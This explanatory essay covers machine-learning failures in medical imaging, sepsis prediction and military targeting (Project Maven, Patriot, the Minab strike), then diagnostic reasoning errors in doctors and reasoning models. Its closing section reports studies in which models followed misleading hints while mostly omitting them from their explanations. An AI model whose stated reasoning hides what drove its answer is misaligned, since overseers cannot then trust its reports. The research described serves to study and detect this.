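A diagnostic label can cover patients whose scans look quite different and who face different risks. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for subgroups that the labels do not record.

One hip-fracture detector had an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in its data by location and appearance. The model had found 98.1 per cent of them overall but only 90 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures, and about 4 of those were subtle, though subtle fractures made up only 6 per cent of the total. A doctor might particularly want help with subtle fractures, but there were too few of them to lower the overall score noticeably.

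The second case involved pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a model trained on the NIH X-rays noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, so the researchers labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. Its overall AUC was 0.87, in line with earlier published results, because 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains.

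So the model was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The shortcut did not work for untreated patients, who were a minority of the cases but for whom the condition can be fatal. The original test could not reveal this because its labels recorded which patients had the disease but not which had a drain.

Rarity alone does not determine which subgroups a model handles badly. In a third experiment, a model sorted X-rays of limbs and joints into normal and abnormal. Images with metal implants made up 11 per cent of the set, but the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98, because metal is easy to see. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76, although 43 per cent of the images showed it. The changes it causes are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60 per cent of these images as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider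 this weakness unlikely to harm patients, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

Researchers also tried to find hidden subgroups by having an algorithm cluster test images according to the features the network had extracted. For pneumothorax, 84 per cent of the cases in the cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17 per cent in the cluster with many errors. The method did not usefully separate images of limbs and joints, and a person would still have to look at the clusters to see what the images in each had in common.

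### Different patients, and a better sepsis model

Performance can fall at a new hospital even when a network had no differences between hospitals to exploit during training. Zech and colleagues also trained networks on one hospital at a time. The AUC of the NIH network still fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and that of the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older, but the two sets of labels also came from different methods, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to the patients. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana.

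The performance of Epic's first sepsis model varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals train it on their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

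The new version provides some of the best recent evidence that such systems can improve. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. The new version performed better at every site.

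The researchers also compared the model's timing with that of clinicians, taking the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment when clinicians suspected sepsis. With its threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the model flagged those cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that moment, depending on the site. Earlier treatment can save lives, but the study did not measure deaths or other outcomes, so it does not show that patients benefited.

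False alarms remain common. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at that threshold did not have sepsis. Staff who responded to every high score would face 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours.

The reported accuracy may also be somewhat too high. The clinical definition still counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a culture taken, so patients with untreated sepsis count as not having it. An alert might also prompt clinicians to order antibiotics and a culture, which would help the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this second effect was small. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per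 cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The model's performance still depended on the patients. It did best at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, and worst at the two specialist referral centres, where sepsis tended to begin later and patients had more complex illnesses. The score threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases also differed between health systems. It was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

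Some other sepsis models have also done well at new sites. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review, reports that Sepsis Watch performed strongly across several health systems, but describes such results as uncommon. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using its improved model in August 2025, but more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Has the problem shrunk?

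For sepsis, better labels and local training have been associated with better results. In imaging, researchers are still looking for reliable ways to find failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups on which imaging models fail do not always match the information developers have, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that small variations in how a hospital acquires its images can reduce accuracy without making an image look unusual to outlier-detection software. It also questions the use of clustering to find failures, because training encourages networks to discard the variation an auditor would want to find.

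Both papers propose new detection methods, but neither measures how often products in use fail. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, observe that people usually discover a shortcut only after a system has started to misclassify images. The researchers who found the pneumonia and COVID-19 shortcuts were looking for them and had access to the models and to images from several hospitals. A hospital that buys a finished product may not have access to the model or to images from other hospitals.

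Recalls give a rough idea of how often products on the market go wrong. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised in the US, or 4.8 per cent, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Half of these recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 devices had reported studies of their clinical performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information about such studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. This association does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. A recall can also result from an ordinary software fault rather than a statistical failure.

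Medical devices can also fail because they receive faulty data or none. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, cite an analysis of events reported to the FDA in which more than 80 per cent involved such problems with acquiring data. These problems can begin outside the model, but the model may still give a confident answer based on a bad reading. The figure probably also reflects which failures people notice. A sensor that stops working is obvious, but if a classifier misses a tumour, people may discover the miss only months later and may never connect it with the software.

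Prospective trials could show whether these products help patients, but few have taken place. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a US trial registry and the medical literature for every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search may have missed trials registered elsewhere. Most devices reach the US market by a route that, as Lunde explains, requires the manufacturer to show only that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If nobody tested the older product thoroughly, the newer one can reach the market with the same gap in evidence.

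## How have weapons and targeting systems failed?

Researchers could expose the failures of X-ray and sepsis models because they had images and patient records to test them on. Outsiders rarely get comparable data for targeting systems. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Most of the public evidence comes from journalists, former officials and inquiries after disasters. It includes clear statistical failures in tests and in the field, but three well-known fatal incidents, in 1988, 2003 and 2026, appear to have had other causes.

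### Why military data fit the battlefield badly

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name covers both a set of computer-vision models, which find and label objects such as vehicles, and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. The platform shows those detections on a map alongside many other kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons.

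Training data were a problem from the start. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that the team began with several years of old drone video it could not use with its current systems. Military volunteers then labelled new footage, but they did so inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

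Much of the early footage came from the Middle East. Algorithms that worked well enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower when the military took them to the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

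This is distribution shift, and a shortcut may have made it worse. A model that had learned to use sand as a clue would fail in a jungle, much as the hypothetical truck classifier would fail on dirt roads. But a model would also fail there if its training data had not included those objects, and Manson's account fits either explanation.

The suppliers retrained the algorithms on satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the scores began to recover. By May 2022, according to Kraus, a US Army corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. But the retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

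Secrecy slows such repairs. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by a former NGA director for analysis, describes relevant images scattered across agencies and classification levels. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need to retrain a model after an opponent adapts. The shortage is worst where a strike depends on fine distinctions. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, but a person choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian types that are harder to distinguish when armies modify them. Approval procedures add to the delay by restricting use to the version of a model that passed.

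Pierson nevertheless considers the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it slowly. The argument that it is mature is strongest for spotting changes across wide areas and tracking objects over time, with people interpreting what the software flags. Pierson also argues that newer models need fewer hand-labelled examples because they are trained on broader data. These points could both be true, and the software could still perform poorly on a new variant of a tank under a net.

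A poorly trained model can also report high confidence. Katie Livingstone's March 2026 article in Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

### How accurate is Maven?

The most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises Bloomberg's finding that, in tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

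The figures are for the computer-vision models and do not separate missed objects from mislabelled ones or include a false-alarm rate. The comparison with analysts also leaves out scale. One satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven's developers argued that their software could search areas no human team could cover and pass what it found to people for checking. The developers also struggled to say whether the software was better or worse than people, because they had no baseline for human accuracy.

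The Bloomberg figures are nearly three years old, and more recent accounts describe progress without giving a comparable percentage. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison measures speed and labour, not whether the system's detections were correct. Manson told The Wire China that the military had collected an enormous number of images of Chinese ships and had demonstrated an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. The 60 per cent average may well be out of date, but problems with unfamiliar conditions have persisted.

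### Camouflage and decoys

Unlike a tumour, an army changes its appearance to get past a classifier, hiding its launchers in whatever way works. An opponent who discovers a type of input that the classifier often gets wrong can raise the overall error rate by presenting it more often, even if it was rare in training. A trick that has worked once is likely to keep working until someone retrains the model.

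Camouflage mainly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets that are not hidden. His company has a human operator make the final decision to strike.

A decoy can cause a false alarm without exposing a statistical failure. If an inflatable launcher looks exactly like a real one to the camera, no classifier or analyst could use that image to tell them apart, just as no one could tell which of ten identical faint shadows was cancer. An infrared camera might show that the decoy has no warm engine. In Arnold and Toner's scenario, by contrast, a person can see that the painted school buses are buses, so the information is in the image and the fitted function handles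 it wrongly.

### When most alerts are false

Even without an opponent's tricks, a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if its targets are scarce. Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 objects in satellite images, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990 objects, or about 100. Then

share of alerts that are right = 9 / (9 + 100), or about 8 per cent.

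The detector classified 99 per cent of the objects correctly. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.9 per cent, because only one object in 1,000 should trigger an alert, but it would miss all of those objects. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

Such a detector can still be useful, because an analyst has 109 objects to examine instead of 10,000. Maven's first users, special operators in Somalia, also found some use for a detector that was often wrong. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the operators soon stopped using the algorithms, which picked up everything. The software also assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off. The operators tried again with help from a Maven contractor, and during a raid an algorithm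 spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. According to Kraus, more than half of its detections were still wrong.

A second check makes alerts much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, about 8 launchers and 1 false alarm would pass both checks, so 89 per cent of the remaining alerts would be right. But if the enemy set out 40 decoys that passed both checks as often as real launchers do, about 32 of them would also remain, and only one alert in five would be right.

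The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the targets are. In an exercise with 1,000 launchers among 10,000 objects, the same detector would raise 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 91 per cent would be correct. Soldiers who learned to trust the detector in that exercise would be badly misled in a war with only 10 launchers, even if every object was of a familiar type.

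### The Patriot and the Tornado

The US Army faced a similar change in proportions in 2003. It sent Patriot air-defence batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required the batteries to fire with little delay. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If a classifier mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

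Early in the invasion, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks air-defence radars. The crew acted on the system's recommendation and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the autonomous operation of the batteries. The crew also received no signal identifying the jet as friendly. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had limited information about the airspace around them.

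The Patriot system used classification rules written by engineers, not learned from examples, so the error was not a statistical failure. It resembled one because the rules gave a wrong answer in conditions the engineers had not planned for. But investigators can compare an aircraft's track with the written criteria, find the condition it met and rewrite that condition, whereas a neural network's weights contain no written condition to correct.

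People had also wrongly assumed that the sky would be full of enemy missiles. In the same war, a Patriot system identified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Its operator agreed without independently checking the evidence, according to a later study that Brookings quotes. The pilot died. The Army has since required a human to decide whether to fire at aircraft. But 17 years later, its manual still allowed automatic fire at anti-radiation missiles, which is how Patriot had classified the Tornado. The safeguard for aircraft therefore depends on the system recognising an aircraft as one.

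### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

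In Reason's terms, the crew's misreading of the display was a slip, because it was a failure of recognition. The captain relied on the crew's reports and so reasoned from a false premise, which makes the decision to fire a reasoning error as well. A more accurate classifier would not have corrected the misreading, because the data were already accurate, but a clearer display of the change in altitude might have helped.

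### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths and cites officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

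The building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Using satellite images, Amnesty International found that a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited by Air Force Times). An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The US military lost track of the change, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. An analyst noticed it in 2019 and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Officers are supposed to check older entries against newer imagery, according to a New York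 Times report carried in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old. If so, it was recent enough to show the wall and the play area, so its age alone does not explain why nobody corrected the entry.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor), cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes officials who similarly told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

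Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on sources involved in the internal review, attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, the sources said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that the Maven Smart System recommended it as a target. Some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much, an instance of automation bias. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, likewise summarises Bloomberg's findings as a chain of failures that began with outdated intelligence. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

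The two sets of sources agree that people left a wrong entry in the database, but they disagree about what happened next. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight on that question because they took part in the review and spoke later. Both sets of sources were anonymous, though, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

On these facts, Minab was not a statistical failure, because the input was false. A program recommending targets in a war with Iran could be expected to include a site listed as an IRGC facility, whether its developers had written its rules or trained it on examples. A human planner with the same entry might well have included it too. The entry resembled those of real military sites, so it was not a rare input either. Albergotti's sources said that the military would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified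 it as a school, and Maven's map outlines schools and other no-strike zones in blue.

For the same reason, Maven's 60 per cent accuracy has little bearing on this case. That figure is for recognising objects in images, and none of these accounts reports that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks. Albergotti even suggests that more automation could have helped, since a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, or an ordinary internet search, might have revealed the school. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether anyone used the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

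AI may still have made the strike more likely by increasing the pace. CSIS credits the Maven Smart System with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Suppose, for illustration, that one target record in 500 is dangerously out of date and nobody checks. At 100 strikes a day, the military would hit a wrong site about once every five days. At 1,000 a day, it would hit two every day, even though the software and records were no less accurate. Whether human approval can be an adequate safeguard at that speed is discussed later.

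The Pentagon's records could show that this diagnosis is wrong. A vision model might have processed recent images of the site and labelled the school as a military building, which would be a statistical failure. Maven might have received the 2019 warning or newer images and still recommended the site, in which case investigators would need to explain how it combined its inputs. Anthropic's language model Claude, which scanned and summarised documents within Maven, might have left a warning out of a summary. Investigators could also correct the database entry and run the software again with everything else unchanged. If it still recommended the school, stale data could not be the whole explanation.

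## How do errors of deliberate reasoning arise in people and machines?

The captain of the USS Vincennes reached a wrong conclusion because he started from a false report. Reasoning can also fail later, when someone weighs the evidence, draws a conclusion or decides not to check it. Medical diagnosis is a good place to study such failures because patient records often preserve some of the steps in the reasoning.

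### Where a diagnosis can go wrong

A doctor gathers findings, forms hypotheses to explain them, weighs the evidence for each, settles on one and rechecks it as new information arrives. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a case in which this process failed near the end. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with a headache and difficulty finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that could have been cancer or an infection, but a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system.

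The man felt better, but repeated scans showed the masses growing. Nobody revisited the diagnosis. Four months after his first visit he returned, disoriented and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

Newman-Toker considers vasculitis a reasonable first hypothesis. The team went wrong in weighing the evidence, because it probably gave too much weight to the man's improvement. Steroids also relieve the symptoms of many brain tumours. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with vasculitis improve on steroids, that 70 per cent of those with a tumour do too, and that the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand. Then

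*P*(vasculitis | improvement) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.70), or about 53 per cent.

On these figures, the improvement should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

The case illustrates two common errors. Anchoring is fixing on a prominent feature early and failing to adjust when later information points elsewhere. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. The doctors kept ordering scans but did not let the results change their view, and a provisional diagnosis gradually became a certain one in the patient's notes. Poor communication contributed, since the pathologist's doubts about the first biopsy did not adequately reach the treating team.

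Anchoring can lead to premature closure. In the simulated emergencies of *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, anchoring was associated with premature closure and a delay in reaching the right diagnosis. The hypothetical doctor who mistook a lung tumour for a scar anchored on the winter's pneumonia and closed the case prematurely, without opening the scan from March.

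### What causes doctors' diagnostic errors?

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality reviews and voluntary reports, then studied the records and interviewed the doctors where possible. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

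Seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and system-related factors, such as poor communication and inefficient procedures, to 65. Each of the 93 cases involved at least one of the two, so 46 must have involved both. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The doctors usually went wrong in putting the evidence together, and premature closure was the most common single cause.

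Some of the 74 cases may not have been reasoning errors in the sense used here, because the cognitive factors included faulty perception, which James Reason would call a slip. The sample included only errors that somebody had noticed and reported, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

Marx, Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) by reviewing patients in random order, whether or not anyone had reported an error. Two physicians examined the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They identified a diagnostic error in 52 patients (15 per cent), 43 of whom came to some harm. The rate depends on which patients are studied. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) reports about 23 per cent among patients at 29 US medical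 centres who had died or been moved to intensive care.

The causes in the Swiss hospitals were much like those Graber and colleagues had found. Doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis, or considered it late, in 40 of the 52 cases. They failed to order a necessary test, or ordered it late, in 31 cases, and gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis in 26. One patient had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and also suspected a blood clot in the lungs. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they attributed it to the suspected clot. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue.

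Colleagues can retrace a doctor's steps but may disagree about whether and where the doctor went wrong. The two Swiss reviewers used the same standard checklist, but independently agreed on only 18 errors. They settled their disagreements in meetings with senior colleagues. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which can make a missed diagnosis look more obvious than it was.

### How an early error carries forward

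Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes sequences of steps that lead to right answers more likely. A model's weights stay fixed while it works on a problem, so the text of its steps serves as its notes. Later steps take these notes as input, so if the third step misstates a blood test result, the twelfth receives the misstatement too.

Even small error rates add up over a long chain. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps, that each step is 98 per cent reliable, that errors are independent of one another, and that any uncorrected error makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a right answer is then

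0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67, or 67 per cent.

With 50 such steps it would be 36 per cent. Real chains can succeed more often than this. A wrong step may not affect the conclusion, and if errors cluster in difficult problems, more of the other chains will be free of them.

### What checking and backtracking change

Now suppose a check after every step corrects half of the errors. Each step becomes 99 per cent reliable, and the chance of a right answer after 20 steps rises to 82 per cent. If the check corrects nine errors in ten, the chance is 96 per cent.

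A check can also replace a right step with a wrong one. If it repairs half of the errors but spoils 1 per cent of the correct steps, each step's reliability is

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.9802.

That is almost the same as without the check, and the chain still gives a right answer only 67 per cent of the time. Because correct steps greatly outnumber errors, a checker helps only if it leaves nearly all the correct steps unchanged.

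A check also achieves little if the checker shares the belief that caused the error. The doctors treating the man with glioblastoma had several scans that could have corrected them, but they read the scans with a diagnosis already in mind. Newman-Toker recommends recording how certain each diagnosis is and taking a diagnostic time-out, a pause to ask what else the illness could be. However, Marx and colleagues report that attempts to reduce diagnostic errors have had limited effects in studies so far, and that clinical trials are largely absent.

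A reasoning model can backtrack by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying another route. The faulty step usually stays in the text, so later steps have to override it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such passages reflect anything inside the model. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. This suggests such passages are more than a habit of style, although the researchers could not consistently match individual passages to individual shifts.

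Reviewing a finished argument differs from backtracking while writing one. In tests reported in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models given a completed chain of steps tended to take the answer from its text without retracing the reasoning. A model that reviews another's work could therefore approve a bad argument by accepting the answer in its last line.

### DeepSeek R1's medical errors

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, looked for errors in DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. They gave the model 100 randomly chosen questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. It answered 93 correctly, and a physician on the team reviewed its reasoning for the seven it got wrong.

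The researchers classed two of the errors as misapplied treatment protocols. The other five were anchoring, mistaking a consequence of a disease for its cause, reading too much into a laboratory value, confusing two forms of an enzyme, and giving too much attention to unlikely diseases.

In one of the protocol errors, the model correctly identified a sudden loss of blood supply to a man's leg and his irregular heartbeat as a risk factor. It then chose surgery to remove the clot and skipped the immediate next step, a drip of the anticoagulant heparin. The man could have lost his leg if a doctor had followed that advice. In the laboratory error, the model recognised a blistering skin disease that is usually treated by drawing blood to reduce the body's iron. It chose a drug instead because the patient's iron reading was normal, although drawing blood can help even then.

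These look like errors a doctor might make, and the researchers compare them to a trained physician's misdiagnoses. The enzyme question is harder to classify. The model wrote, in effect, that an enzyme with a high affinity for its target must also have a high maximum speed, which is false. The false premise makes this a reasoning error, but the premise may have come from a poor fit to the training data, so a statistical failure can produce the first step of a reasoning error.

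In another case, about a vomiting baby, the model's written steps led to the right option, but it then gave a different answer. Moëll and colleagues list this as the anchoring error, but anchoring can't be the whole explanation if the reasoning ended at the right option.

The reasoning behind wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest that hospitals could treat long reasoning as a warning sign. That might work, but harder questions probably take more steps to answer, so the length may not have caused the errors. There were also only seven wrong answers, which is too few to set a reliable cut-off for length.

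The study had a single medical reviewer, and R1 is now an old model, so its 7 per cent error rate is weak evidence about current systems. Even in 2025, not all models made the same errors. When the researchers gave the seven questions to ChatGPT-4o and asked it to reason first, it answered six correctly. That comparison is somewhat biased towards ChatGPT-4o, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had got wrong, and R1 might also have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt.

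### Can familiar steps solve an unfamiliar problem?

Writing out steps can help a model with problems unlike any it has trained on. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by way of French, even if it has never seen an English text paired with a German one. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, proved a limit on how badly this can go:

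risk on the whole task ≤ *C* × (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R*<sub>*T*</sub>)

Here *T* is the number of steps. Each *R* is the model's risk on one step when all the earlier steps are correct. Risk is the model's average penalty for giving the right output too low a probability. The multiplier *C* depends on the length of a step and the largest possible penalty, but not on *T*.

A final answer can be wrong only if at least one step goes wrong first, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. In the 20-step example, that sum is 20 × 2 per cent, or 40 per cent, while the true failure rate is 33 per cent. Unlike the earlier calculation, this proof does not assume that the errors are independent.

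The theorem has demanding assumptions. The model must have trained on steps of the same kinds, in the same distribution, as those in the new task. The text must carry forward all the information the next step needs, and the same predictor must handle every step. The analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning and searching among several possible chains, both important in current reasoning models. *C* is more than twice the number of word fragments in a step, so for steps of ten fragments it exceeds 20. The bound helps explain why familiar steps are useful, but it will rarely guarantee that a particular model is safe.

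If the steps themselves are unfamiliar, the bound gains another term for each mismatch. A chain of reasoning therefore does not protect against misreading a rare finding at the start. If the model's first step describes the woman's sarcoma as scar tissue, the model can reason soundly from that description and still conclude that she should be sent home.

Liang and colleagues also trained a small language model to perform sequences of operations on strings of symbols. Models trained on three-step examples with the steps written out were right 99 per cent of the time on new three-step tasks and 79 per cent of the time on nine-step tasks. Without written steps, the figures were 76 and 5 per cent. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step tasks would have been about 98 per cent if each step had stayed as reliable as in the three-step tasks and errors had been independent. Individual steps evidently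 became less reliable in longer tasks, perhaps because the models had not been trained on such long lists of operations.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A flaw in a model's written reasoning explains a wrong answer only if the reasoning led to that answer. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, asked two language models to explain their wrong answers to Swiss exam questions. The facts were right but the conclusion was wrong in 9 of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 13 errors with English prompts, and in 5 of GPT-4o's 12.

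One question was about a boy who had cut his finger and could not bend either of its two outer joints. In its explanation, Claude correctly linked each joint to its own tendon and said that both tendons must be impaired, but it answered that only one was cut. This looks like an invalid step in reasoning. In the published examples, however, the models gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer.

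Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, but the steps may still omit what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74, 80 and 85 per cent of cases respectively, although they had answered 86 to 92 per cent correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never mentioned it.

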